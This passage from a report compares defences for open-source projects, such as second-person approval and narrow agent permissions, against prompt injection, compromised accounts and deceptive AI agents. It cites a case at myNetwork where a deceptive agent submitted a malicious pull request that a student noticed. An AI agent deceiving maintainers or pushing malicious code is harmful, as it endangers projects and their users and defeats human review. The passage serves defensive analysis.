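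| Approval by a second person | Protects the code but uses up reviewers' time (E) | Helps (R) | Helps if the account can't bypass it (E) | Helps if somebody looks closely (E) | Can stop a merge, but not a leak (E) |
| Narrow permissions for the project's agent | No effect (R) | Helps if the project runs it (R) | No effect (R) | No effect (R) | Helps most (E) |

The evidence on controls against floods is mostly the impressions of maintainers who chose those controls themselves. The evidence on injection is better, because Isbarov and colleagues tested several of these defences in real workflows.

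Some of the evidence on trusted accounts comes from attacks not known to involve an AI agent. Chiang points out that the malicious releases in both the xz attack and Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through software packages, came from already trusted developer accounts. A vouching system would have let those accounts through. Datadog's protected branch, by contrast, stopped an intruder with stolen access from changing the main code.

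Approval by a second person is the only control in the table that has caught a deceptive agent, but in that case, at myNetwork, a student who could not approve or reject the malicious code was the one who noticed it. He had time to read one suspicious pull request carefully, which a maintainer with 20 in the queue might not have had. A cap on pull requests could therefore help against deception by giving reviewers more time for each change.
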